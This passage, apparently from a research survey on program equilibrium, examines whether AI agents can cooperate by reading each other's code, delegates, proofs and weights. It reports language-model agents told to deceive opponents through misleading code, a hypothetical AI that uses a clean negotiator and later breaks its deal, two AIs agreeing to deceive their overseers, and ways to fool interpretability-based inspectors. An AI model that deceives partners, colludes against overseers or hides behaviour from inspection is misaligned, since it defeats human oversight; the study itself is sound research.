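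Players may also choose among the programs at random, and the resulting game has 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all its other equilibria can be mixed. They fall into three groups:

| Extreme equilibria | How often both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Always | 2 |
| 1 | 11 times in 18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Never | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least one ninth. No other program appears in all of them. One mixture at this minimum contains two thirds CooperateBot, two ninths TitForTatBot and one ninth DupocBot. A DefectBot entering it would earn 3 points from each CooperateBot and nothing from the others, for an average of 2, the same as the cooperators. OBot would also break even. It gets 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from TitForTatBot, which it deceives, and would do better if it didn't fail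 against DupocBot. A small share of programs that require proof of cooperation can thus protect a large majority that never check whether their partner will cooperate.

The researchers simulated 1,000 populations with randomly drawn starting shares of each program to see which equilibrium they would reach. A program's share grew whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, with DupocBot surviving in each. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived alongside it in 955 of them.

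Full cooperation still won in nearly all populations when the researchers changed the set-up. After they added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, full cooperation won in 97.5% of populations, and 23 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the unsolved question, it won in 95.9%.

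These populations get started easily because reading code and being readable don't reduce an agent's payoff. Two DupocBots among DefectBots each get 2 from each other and 0 from the defectors, which is also what the defectors get from one another. If being legible reduced an agent's payoff at all, legible agents would again need the minimum share of the population that the adoption inequality requires. The random starting points also gave every program some share of the population, whereas a real market might contain no program that demands proof.

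### How much a program has to see

Real agents rarely see each other's full code. In a second set of experiments, Duclaux and colleagues replaced the code with a signal that gave each program a probability for each of its eight possible opponents. Each program had a level of *caution*, which was the confidence it needed before it cooperated. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperated only if it saw at least an 80% chance that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it were sure who the opponent was.

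The *transparency* of a signal is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that it removes on average. A signal with transparency 0 reveals nothing about the opponent, and one with transparency 1 identifies it exactly. The researchers tested two types of signal, one that made programs with similar moves look alike and one that made programs with similar code look alike.

At caution 0.8 with the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. That is about as much information as narrowing eight equally likely opponents down to three. The threshold rose with caution for both types of signal:

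| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural signal | Transparency needed, code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Similarity in code is enough at lower transparency than similarity in behaviour when programs are fairly trusting, but similarity in behaviour works better when they are cautious. The bottom row follows from the design. Short of full transparency, the signals always leave some probability on every program, so a program that requires certainty can never reach it.

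Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, they instead cycled without settling, and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time. The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about the unsolved logical question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but it no longer begins at a single point.

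If deployed agents behaved like this, developers might gain almost nothing from making their systems somewhat more legible, but a great deal from a small further increase. In a market, the change would be more gradual, because partners differ in caution and the less cautious would start cooperating at lower levels of legibility. Partial transparency also removes DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a program that acts on probabilities can mistake a defector for a cooperator and get −1.

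### Changes the other side cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues prove that when players can make hidden changes to their programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. The theorem depends on a condition they call *undetectable deviations*. A player meets it if, whatever its program learns about the other side, the player could have submitted a program that looks the same from outside and makes whichever move the player prefers.

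Suppose both players cooperate and A has undetectable deviations. A can replace its program with a look-alike that defects. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. If both players have undetectable deviations, the same reasoning rules out every other outcome in which a player could gain by changing its move.

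Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is ruled out if even one player can defect unseen. If A can do so, it defects in every equilibrium, because defecting is its better move whatever B does. B then does best to defect too. An agent therefore gains nothing by letting its partner read its code if it cannot detect the partner's defection.

The theorem applies only if the player can hide every such change. It does not cover an inspector who catches some defectors and misses others, which is probably the usual situation with neural networks. It also does not rule out CliqueBot's method. If B has a trusted copy of A's weights, B can detect any replacement by comparing the two files, even if it cannot tell what the replacement would do. B then relies on whatever convinced it that the original would cooperate.

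### Learners that can predict each other

Unlike the programs in these models, trained systems change as they learn. Hutter studied transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for its results. Ordinary learners did not converge on cooperation, but learners that anticipate how their opponent will learn did. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), whose own experiments had language models write the programs, cites Hutter's study as showing that transparent reinforcement learning agents do not converge on cooperation, which is true only of the ordinary learners.

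Hutter's agents were simple, each described by four probabilities: how often it predicted the other's move before choosing, how often it cooperated without predicting, how often it cooperated after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperated after predicting defection. Each agent could predict the other exactly, and both adjusted their probabilities after each one-round game. Each agent scored 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection.

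Ordinary learners, which moved toward whatever would raise their own payoff if the other stayed the same, ended up always defecting. Hutter also started some of them close to a cooperative strategy, so that they cooperated about 95% of the time when they predicted cooperation, but their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. Against a partner that nearly always reciprocates, cooperating without checking first earns a slightly higher payoff, because a check occasionally predicts a defection and sets off retaliation. The learners therefore checked less, until defecting raised their payoff again.

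The other learners accounted for how their own changes would affect the opponent's next adjustment. They learned to reward predicted cooperation, and two of them averaged about 29 points each, out of a maximum of 30. So in Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma, transparency led to cooperation only for agents that also had a suitable way of learning.

Transparency helped much less in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both swerve, each gets 30. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, each gets −30. Some learners won by visibly committing to drive straight on, which forced the other to swerve. With one simplified learning rule and strong anticipation, each expected the other to give way, and both drove straight on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two sides want the same deal, but when they disagree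 about which deal to make, an agent that can read its partner can also use what it reads to push for a better share.

### Who pays for the reading

Duclaux and colleagues' populations are also vulnerable to the drift away from checking. Once the defectors have disappeared, CooperateBot and DupocBot both earn 2, but only because DupocBot's proof search doesn't reduce its payoff. If searching reduced it even slightly, CooperateBot would earn more and spread. A DefectBot entering a population of just these two would start to gain once DupocBot's share fell much below a third. The pressure to be legible depends on partners that keep checking, and they have a reason to stop when everyone seems trustworthy.

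One answer is a program that defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore scores 3 points by defecting against CooperateBot, and still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. This holds if proofs can be any length. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with limited-length proofs, but whether it cooperates with itself depends on the same kind of unsolved question about proof length.

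The search for a proof can also be much faster. Trying every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but Critch and colleagues note that programs that try the right proof first finish in a fraction of a second. An agent that wants a deal could therefore send the proof along with its code, and its partner would only have to check it. This would shift most of the work from the reader to the agent that wants to be trusted, which would have to be built so that a proof exists.

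The models do not let agents decide whether to be transparent. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer outside the game controls. Their concern is collusion, which gives this designer a reason to keep transparency low. An earlier framework by Adam Tauman Kalai and others did let players choose whether to open their programs to inspection. None of the population experiments makes an agent give up anything to become transparent or lets it stay opaque while the others open up, so they show what agents would gain from transparency but not whether agents or developers would give anything up for it.

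The size of the programs matters at least as much. DupocBot can prove something about CooperateBot because CooperateBot's code is a single instruction. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between their toy programs and large neural networks, and suggest that interpretability tools could help agents reason about one another. Critch and colleagues argue that agents may not need formal logic, as long as they can represent programs, derive new beliefs from old ones, and reason about how much computation those derivations take. Until such methods work for trained networks, a DupocBot playing against one will usually find no proof and defect, even if the network would have cooperated.

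## Opaque agents that send a readable program in their place

An agent built on a neural network could write a short program to negotiate or act for it, and let its partner read that program instead of the network. The program is called a *delegate*, and the agent is its *principal*. Like the "cooperation routine" that LessWrong participants discussed in 2012, delegates could weaken the pressure on agents to become readable themselves.

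### A debate about whether AIs could trust one another

In August 2023 George Hotz, a programmer famous for hacking computer systems, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AIs to make deals with one another and leave humanity with nothing. They disagreed about whether two such AIs could both cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hotz wrote the next day that he was 99% sure they could not (geohot, 2023, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

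Hotz expected AIs to always remain masses of unreadable weights. Researchers had shown that small, purpose-built programs can cooperate by proving things about each other, but Hotz did not see how any practical AI agent could do the same. Hotz would also be extremely reluctant to hand over source code in a negotiation. A LessWrong participant who summarised Hotz's side added that AIs would have a reason to send each other false information. Hotz welcomed the prospect of AIs always betraying one another, because they would then be unable to unite against people.

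A commenter on the LessWrong post *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate* replied that nobody has to prove anything about the AIs themselves. The AIs can "submit legible programs (or formal company bylaws)" that reason about each other, while the AIs stay inscrutable. In one version, each AI sends its program to a neutral computer, which lets the programs read each other, runs them, and announces only the result. The deal takes effect if the programs agree, and otherwise each AI does whatever it would have done without a deal.

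Program equilibrium then works for the delegates, whatever kind of agent the principals are. Some of the code-reading programs that Critch and colleagues studied reward other programs for being legible, and an opaque agent could get that reward by writing a legible delegate. Because people and companies could do the same, AIs would lose some of the advantage in cooperation that Dai's argument gives them.

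A delegate also answers part of Hotz's worry about secrecy, because it doesn't have to contain the principal's weights or plans. But it can still reveal the principal's bargaining position. Readable delegates make it possible to keep a bargain, but they don't settle how to divide the gains. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $900 for something the seller would sell for $500. If the buyer's delegate contains the line "accept any price up to 900", the seller's delegate can read it and ask for $900. The buyer would do better to send a delegate that refuses to pay more than $600. If the seller then sends one that refuses anything below $800, the delegates can't agree on a price, and the two sides lose a deal worth $400 between them.

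### Who makes the principal keep the deal

The commenter who proposed delegates also named the main difficulty, which is that even if the programs agree, each side needs a reason to expect that the agent that sent the other program will keep the agreement. A participant who took Hotz's side elsewhere on the forum imagined an AI that sends a negotiator with no knowledge of the AI's real goals, uses it to win as many concessions as possible, and later breaks the deal. Such a delegate would pass any inspection because its code would contain nothing false.

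How much this matters depends on what the delegate controls. Suppose an agent wants to buy a digital token for $100. The buyer and seller transfer the money and the token to an account that a program controls. If both arrive by noon, the program swaps them, and if only one arrives, the program returns it. Nobody can withdraw anything or change the rules before then. The buyer's network may have planned to take the token and keep the money, but it can't. The seller can therefore ignore the network, check a few lines of code, and confirm that nobody holds a key that could change them. But the program can't guarantee anything it doesn't control. If the token is a licence for software that doesn't work, the swap still goes through.

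A promise not to attack is harder to secure this way, because a valid proof about the delegates does not bind the AIs that sent them. Suppose two AIs each command a fleet of armed drones, and their delegates read each other, prove that both will cooperate, and announce a truce. The AIs still control their drones, so they face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before. They could give a joint program control of the launch systems, but that would cover only the drones that both sides know about, not a hidden fleet or one that either side builds next year. To rule those out, each AI would have to watch the other's factories or understand the other AI itself.

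The delegate's control does not have to be perfect. Suppose a principal that tries to override its delegate succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt cancels the deal and leaves both sides with 0. With the usual payoffs, trying earns 3*p* on average and keeping the deal earns 2, so an attempt is worthwhile only if *p* is above two thirds. If a successful override were worth 20 points because it removed the rival for good, a chance of just over 10% would be enough. If a failed attempt had no consequences, the principal would gain by trying, however small the chance of success. Delegates are therefore much better suited to ordinary trade, where cheating brings a modest gain, than to conflicts that one successful betrayal can settle.

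Another commenter on the same post thought the main question was how an agent can know that the code it received is the code the other side is running. Programmers call this the "trusting trust" problem. For a delegate, a neutral computer solves much of it by running the same file that the other side read. The parties must then trust the computer, which is easier to examine than a rival's data centre. But this establishes only what the delegate does, because the principal runs on its own machines, outside the neutral computer's control.

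### Language models as authors and readers of delegates

Contests between programs written by people give the delegate argument little support. In a LessWrong tournament with 21 entries, the three highest scorers ignored the other program's source code and chose their moves at random. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalled another tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you". A defector can copy such a string. One participant in the discussion of the Hotz debate suspected that people had failed to write programs that did what they wanted, a task that language models might take over.

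Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can read and write such programs. For the reading test, they took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The programs averaged 76 lines, and some chose their moves partly at random. A model saw the code and had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. To make sure the models were following the logic, they removed comments and revealing class names. In the hardest version, they replaced every name with a meaningless string.

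OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 88.0% correct when only the class names and comments were missing and 84.2% on the hardest version. DeepSeek-V3 reached 87.6% on the easier of these two versions when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning greatly improved the scores of weaker models. On the original code, Mistral Small scored 40.2% without reasoning and 79.7% with it. The models made more mistakes on programs that involved chance.

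These scores are well above the two thirds at which conditional cooperation became worthwhile in the earlier example, but the test is easier than a real negotiation. Someone who always gave the more common of the two answers would get at least half right. The question also concerns only one opponent, so a program that cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, and defects against everyone else, would count as cooperative. In addition, the 239 programs were not written to fool a reader.

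In the second experiment, two agents had an incentive to fool each other. Both ran the Chinese model Kimi-K2, and each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a game for it. They then saw each other's code and results and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. Each program also received the opposing program's current code when it ran. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player scores 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour, so leaving the other's coins alone counts as cooperation.

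The researchers told one group of agents only to maximise their score, a cooperative group to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a deceptive group to deceive where it helped, including through misleading code. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints often, but they did not substantially outscore the agents they played. All three types did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types, and often wrote defences against the tricks they had seen in the previous version.

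The programs read each other's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, since GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of later strategies as independent of the opponent's last program. But they increasingly did so by looking at past results when they rewrote their programs, instead of having the programs inspect code during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on short rules that copy the other side's last move, which requires no access to source code. Within ten versions, reliance on past behavior was displacing reliance on legible code. The Prisoner's Dilemma programs became simpler and so easier to read, although no partner had demanded it. The Coin Game programs grew more complex for most of the experiment because the task required it.

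To see which type would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores from these pairings to simulate competing populations, much as Duclaux and colleagues did. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. Perfectly transparent code therefore did not guarantee that honesty would win.

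The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models probably read such programs more accurately but also write more convincing traps, so agents could now be fooled either more or less often than in these tests. The experiment also avoids the enforcement problem, because a program's choice counted as its agent's move and the agent could not overrule it afterwards.

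### Delegates that come with a proof

A partner could rely less on its own reading if a delegate came with a proof of what it does. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described a method he calls vericoding for producing programs with such proofs. A person writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. An AI then writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker, which Tegmark put at about 300 lines of Python, checks the proof. The program and the proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a partner who trusts the checker needs to understand only the specification.

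Success varied with the programming language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the paper behind Tegmark's figures, reports success rates of 82.2% for Dafny, 44.2% for Verus and 26.8% for Lean. Dafny automates much of the proving. Verus, a tool for verifying programs in Rust, requires proofs about details of real machines, such as numbers that grow too large for the memory set aside for them. The models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics and had seen few proofs about programs. On one new set of numerical tasks in Lean, all the models together solved only 7.6%.

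Tegmark reported that AI models' success rate at proving programs correct, when people supply the program, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% includes every task that at least one of the models solved. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%.

Newer tests show how much these rates depend on the tasks. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, about half the earlier rate for that language. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores the stages separately. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code 72.6% of the time and an adequate specification 52.3% of the time, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. Language models have already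 written most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proofs, for example.

Even with better proving, agents still need a good specification. For the token sale, someone might specify that "the money leaves the account only after the token has arrived". A program that never pays anyone satisfies this, so the seller also needs a guarantee that the swap happens whenever both deposits arrive in time. *VeriBench*, which presents 452 tasks that start from ordinary Python code, argues that many earlier tests leave out part of the path from a developer's code to a verified program. If two agents have opposed interests, the one that notices a gap in the specification can send a delegate with a valid proof and still cheat.

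Hotz had a different objection to formal languages. He argued that people avoid them because working programs are harder to find in them, and that a competitor that never writes a bug is working too slowly to win. This objection is about how much legibility slows development, and it applies most strongly to whole agents. A company that had to prove every part of its agent correct might well fall behind, but proving a few dozen lines that hold a payment until noon would hardly slow it down.

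### What competition would favour

The two requirements on a delegate conflict. A delegate that controls more is harder for its principal to override, but it also has to handle more situations, which makes it harder to read. In Dai's merger, the extreme case, the successor controls everything, but it has to be about as capable as the two AIs were, and nobody knows how to write such a system in a few hundred readable lines. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. If so, delegates could gradually take over more of what their principals do. Tegmark proposes deploying only the verified code, without the network.

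Delegates also affect whether redesign is worthwhile, *q*(2 − *V*) > *c*, because *V* includes whatever an opaque agent can earn through them. Suppose delegates secure 80% of the possible deals, each worth 2 points, which makes *V* 1.6. An agent that made itself fully legible could then gain at most 0.4 points per encounter, so it wouldn't redesign itself if that used up 0.5 points per encounter. But suppose the other 20% of deals are truces and mergers worth 10 points each. Full legibility would then gain an agent an average of 2 points per encounter with legible partners, and would be worthwhile once more than a quarter of all partners were legible. The pressure on agents to redesign themselves therefore depends on the value of the deals that delegates can't secure.

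Businesses already use automated negotiators, many of them opaque. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) points to advertisers who leave their bidding to software and to people who give tasks to language-model agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a Walmart platform that negotiates with suppliers on a scale human negotiators could not manage. A supplier can accept this because it can read the resulting contract, and a court can enforce that contract against Walmart however the software arrived at it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that agents hand tasks to one another with clear specifications and an explicit transfer of authority and responsibility. These arrangements reward readable terms and put much less pressure on anyone to make the negotiating agent readable.

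Overseers would gain something from such terms. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner expect regulators and security teams to be able to audit submitted programs, which they could not do with weights. But the overseers have to be able to see the programs. A neutral computer that outputs only the result would protect a company's secrets, but it would also hide an agreement between two AIs to deceive the people in charge of them. Even an overseer who has read every delegate knows only what the agent has agreed to, because the agent's behavior still depends on its neural network wherever no delegate controls its actions.

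## Trying to prove what a trained network will pursue

When no delegate controls an agent's actions, a partner who wants assurance has to learn something about the agent's neural network. The strongest assurance would be a proof, and what it must show depends on the deal.

A *behaviour property* is a statement that the output has a stated feature for every input in a stated set, such as "for every offer of up to 200 words, the agent agrees to pay at most $600". Someone could in principle check this by trying every such offer. A behaviour property is enough for a single purchase, but a merger needs a *goal property*, which is a statement about what the system would pursue in situations that nobody has listed. An example is "the merged successor would go on dividing its gains fairly after inventing a technology that neither party had imagined".

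### Two goals with one record

Suppose an agent trades repeatedly with one partner for the payoffs used earlier: 2 points for a deal that both sides keep, and 3 for cheating a partner who keeps it. After the first breach, the partner never deals with the agent again. The agent's goal might be to keep its word, or it might be to collect as many points as possible.

As long as at least one more deal is to come, both goals lead to the same choice. Cheating now earns 3 points and nothing afterwards, while keeping this deal and the next earns 4. The second goal favours cheating only in the last deal, where it earns 3 points instead of 2. A merger is such a deal, because the two sides make no more deals after it. If every test comes before the last deal, the two goals produce identical behaviour, however many tests the partner runs.

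Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the example of a mouse that walks through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or just something yellow. Swapping the cheese for a lemon would help show whether it wants cheese or something yellow, but an observer can always think of finer distinctions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure an agent's goals objectively, and that such measurements only describe how well the observer's model fits the agent. Even a trading partner who accepts this has a problem, because explanations that fit an agent's past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new deal.

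### How far behaviour narrows the options

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its next choice, because the agent also acts on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The observer knows that the AI's goal is the best average outcome. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works in ordinary patients, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. Now it has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure.

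The researchers wrote down two internal models that the AI might have. Their equations give these success rates:

| Patients and treatment | First internal model | Second internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, A | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary patients, B | 60% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, B | 80% | 40% |

The two models also give the same figures for how often each outcome occurs together with good blood pressure in ordinary patients, so no observation of those patients can distinguish the models. But an AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment B, and an AI with the second would give them treatment A.

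Bellot and colleagues proved how much an observer can still conclude. In this example, the AI's own estimate of B's advantage over A must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any observations, it could lie between −1 and 1. Since the range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The range shrinks if the new condition was already common in the cases observed. If 90% of ordinary patients had good blood pressure instead of 40%, the range would be 0.2 wide instead of 1.2, which would often be narrow enough to rule one treatment out.

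These bounds quantify the earlier point that a record is a weak guide to new situations. An agent that makes mistakes is harder to predict than they imply, because they assume that the AI always takes the action its own model rates best and that it has correctly learned the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

A partner might instead look for the goal in the weights. Rajcic and Søgaard tried this with up to 1,000 very simple networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks. They trained another program, a classifier, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and a more flexible one also failed. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals have no unique pattern in the weights, since many different sets of weights can perform the same task.

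The experiment shows only that someone can have all of a network's weights, and hundreds of labelled examples to learn from, and still have to guess about something very simple. The researchers acknowledge that the failure may lie in the classifiers. The "goals" were also just sorting tasks, and someone could probably have told the networks apart by running each on a few examples.

Researchers have had more success with activations, the numbers that a network computes while it runs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model with about 20 billion weights, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Small classifiers that they trained on its activations recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and moves that the agent was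 planning several steps ahead. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map and the planned moves.

But the prompt had told the agent where to go, so the classifiers located a goal that the researchers had assigned. That is very different from finding out what a system would pursue without instructions. Even in this simple setting, the agent's behaviour was hard to interpret. In mazes with a key that opened nothing, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. An observer could describe this as a second goal of collecting keys, or as a habit from mazes where keys matter. Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for deciding such questions.

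### Why proofs about behaviour grow so long

Properties of a network's behaviour are easier to state precisely, and researchers have proved some for small trained networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single layer and, judging by its dimensions, about 8,300 weights. The researchers wanted to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

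The simplest proof runs the network on every one of the 16.8 million inputs. To find shorter ones, the researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention, meaning influence on the result, as the number just below it, and the network then copies whatever gets the most. With part of this explanation, the researchers proved that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four. With the full explanation, they could skip most of these checks too. They tried 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

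| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use it with the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are the same in every row and are right 99.9% of the time. The proved figure falls because the explanation is incomplete. Whatever it leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for that noise doing the most damage possible. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors". When they separately approximated each of the tables of weights that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound was worthless.

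Depth makes this much worse. If each layer of a network could at worst double an error, a proof covering 50 layers would have to allow for an error about a quadrillion times the original, even if real errors never grow. Gross and colleagues suggest that there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays small. They propose settling for arguments about the typical case, which would help an engineer but offer less protection against a partner that has deliberately hidden something.

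More recent work has moved from toy networks to parts of language models. Interpretability researchers often train a readable stand-in for one layer of a model, which breaks the layer's activity into features with labels such as "cultivating a pathogen". Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the dominant features change easily. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about a pathogen culture switched them to features about workplace culture. An overseer who relied on the features would have blocked the original sentence and allowed the reworded one.

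Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification, the mathematical proof of a system's properties, to set an upper limit on how far a stand-in can depart from the real layer when someone rewords a text. Taking this limit into account when training the stand-in lowered the limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. But only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20. Part of the instability came from GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings. Verification tools cannot yet do this for a whole language model, so each guarantee covers a single layer.

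### What no verifier can do

Better tools may shorten these proofs, but there are also mathematical limits. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever break a deal. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in isolation and breaks a deal as soon as P finishes. The new program breaks a deal if and only if P finishes, so checking it would also show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

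In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (March 2026) applied such results to the question of whether an AI system behaves as it should on an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal argues that a verification method can have any two of the following properties but not all three: it never approves a bad system, it approves every good one, and it finishes in a reasonable time.

Rice's theorem applies only to systems that can carry out any computation. As Agarwal points out, today's language models fall outside it because they read a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision. Verifying them is instead *NP-hard*. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, this means no method can check every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. A verifier could in principle try every input, since there are finitely many, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word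 fragments, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of 100 fragments.

Agarwal's second argument is that tests can fail to distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. For example, a system might receive a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if the number exceeds a fixed threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers, so tests that include no inputs in that range give the same results for both.

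This argument holds for tests, but Agarwal wrongly extends it to every fast verification method. Someone who can open the system and read the number 0.04 knows at once that it is aligned. Agarwal's own experiment also went beyond tests. For a network with 129 weights, a standard tool tracked whole ranges of values through the weights and proved a property for infinitely many inputs, covering 49% of the target region. Its estimates became too loose for larger areas. The limit on testing therefore applies when agents show only their behaviour, and the limit from NP-hardness applies when a verifier must handle any network it receives.

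None of these results rules out a proof about a particular program. A program whose only instruction is "cooperate" provably cooperates. A verifier can also reject every program it cannot analyze and approve only those built to make proofs easy. DupocBot does this when it defects against programs too complicated for a short proof of cooperation. In Agarwal's terms, such a verifier gives up the requirement that it approve every good system.

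Agents benefit from redesigning themselves to pass a verifier of this kind. The general limits make this benefit more likely to last, because they rule out a fast verifier that works on every agent without redesign. But they don't rule out a method that works well enough on the networks developers actually train.

### Language models that read weights

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that such methods are possible, at least for small networks. In both, a language model received another network's weights as printed numbers.

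*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tested whether DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-sized open-weight model, could tell from a small network's weights how it would play a repeated game. Each network had 1,218 weights and followed a simple rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. Asked for a network's next move after each of 15 possible histories, the model got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. It wrote down the whole rule correctly in 62 of 66 replies, with each answer checked on every sequence of up to ten opposing moves. Disguising the rule by reordering and rescaling parts of the network made no measurable difference. It also didn't matter whether the network had learned its rule in training or Crayton had built it in.

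The language model succeeded where Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers failed because it carried out the network's calculation step by step, while the classifiers searched for a statistical pattern across many sets of weights. The step-by-step method works well when the calculation is short and amounts to a simple rule.

Such networks are also easy to understand from outside. A basic search program that could only query the network, and knew how many internal states the rule had, recovered all eight rules in its test set from 256 answers. A known limit on memory makes testing far more conclusive. An agent whose rule has at most five states cannot count to its thousandth deal and then cheat, and a partner who knows this limit can identify the rule completely with a finite set of tests. An agent could therefore gain some trust by proving that its memory is small, without explaining anything else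 about itself, but few agents could be useful with so little memory.

The model did much worse at repair. Crayton changed two weights in a network, which was enough to alter one output and make the network play badly. The model found the fault in 5 of 18 replies and corrected it in 4. This should worry a partner searching for planted flaws, although the task was harder than plain reading because the model also had to work out what good play would have been.

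In the other study, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 four networks of 13,586 weights, each trained to play a different Atari game, and asked which game each one played. Claude reliably identified three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It recognised Pong and Freeway every time but never Ms. Pac-Man. Some of this success came from recall. The networks read the console's memory directly, and Claude matched the memory locations with the largest weights to published maps it remembered of where Pong and Breakout store the ball and the players.

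When Claude had nothing to recognise, it tended to give the most common answer. It answered English in all 15 runs when asked what language three text models had learned, although one had learned Python code and another romanised Japanese. Kundu also added unused inputs and outputs to networks trained on simple control tasks so that their shape would not reveal the task, and in 47 of 56 runs Claude named a well-known task that happened to have the same shape. A developer who wanted to mislead an AI inspector could disguise a network in the same way.

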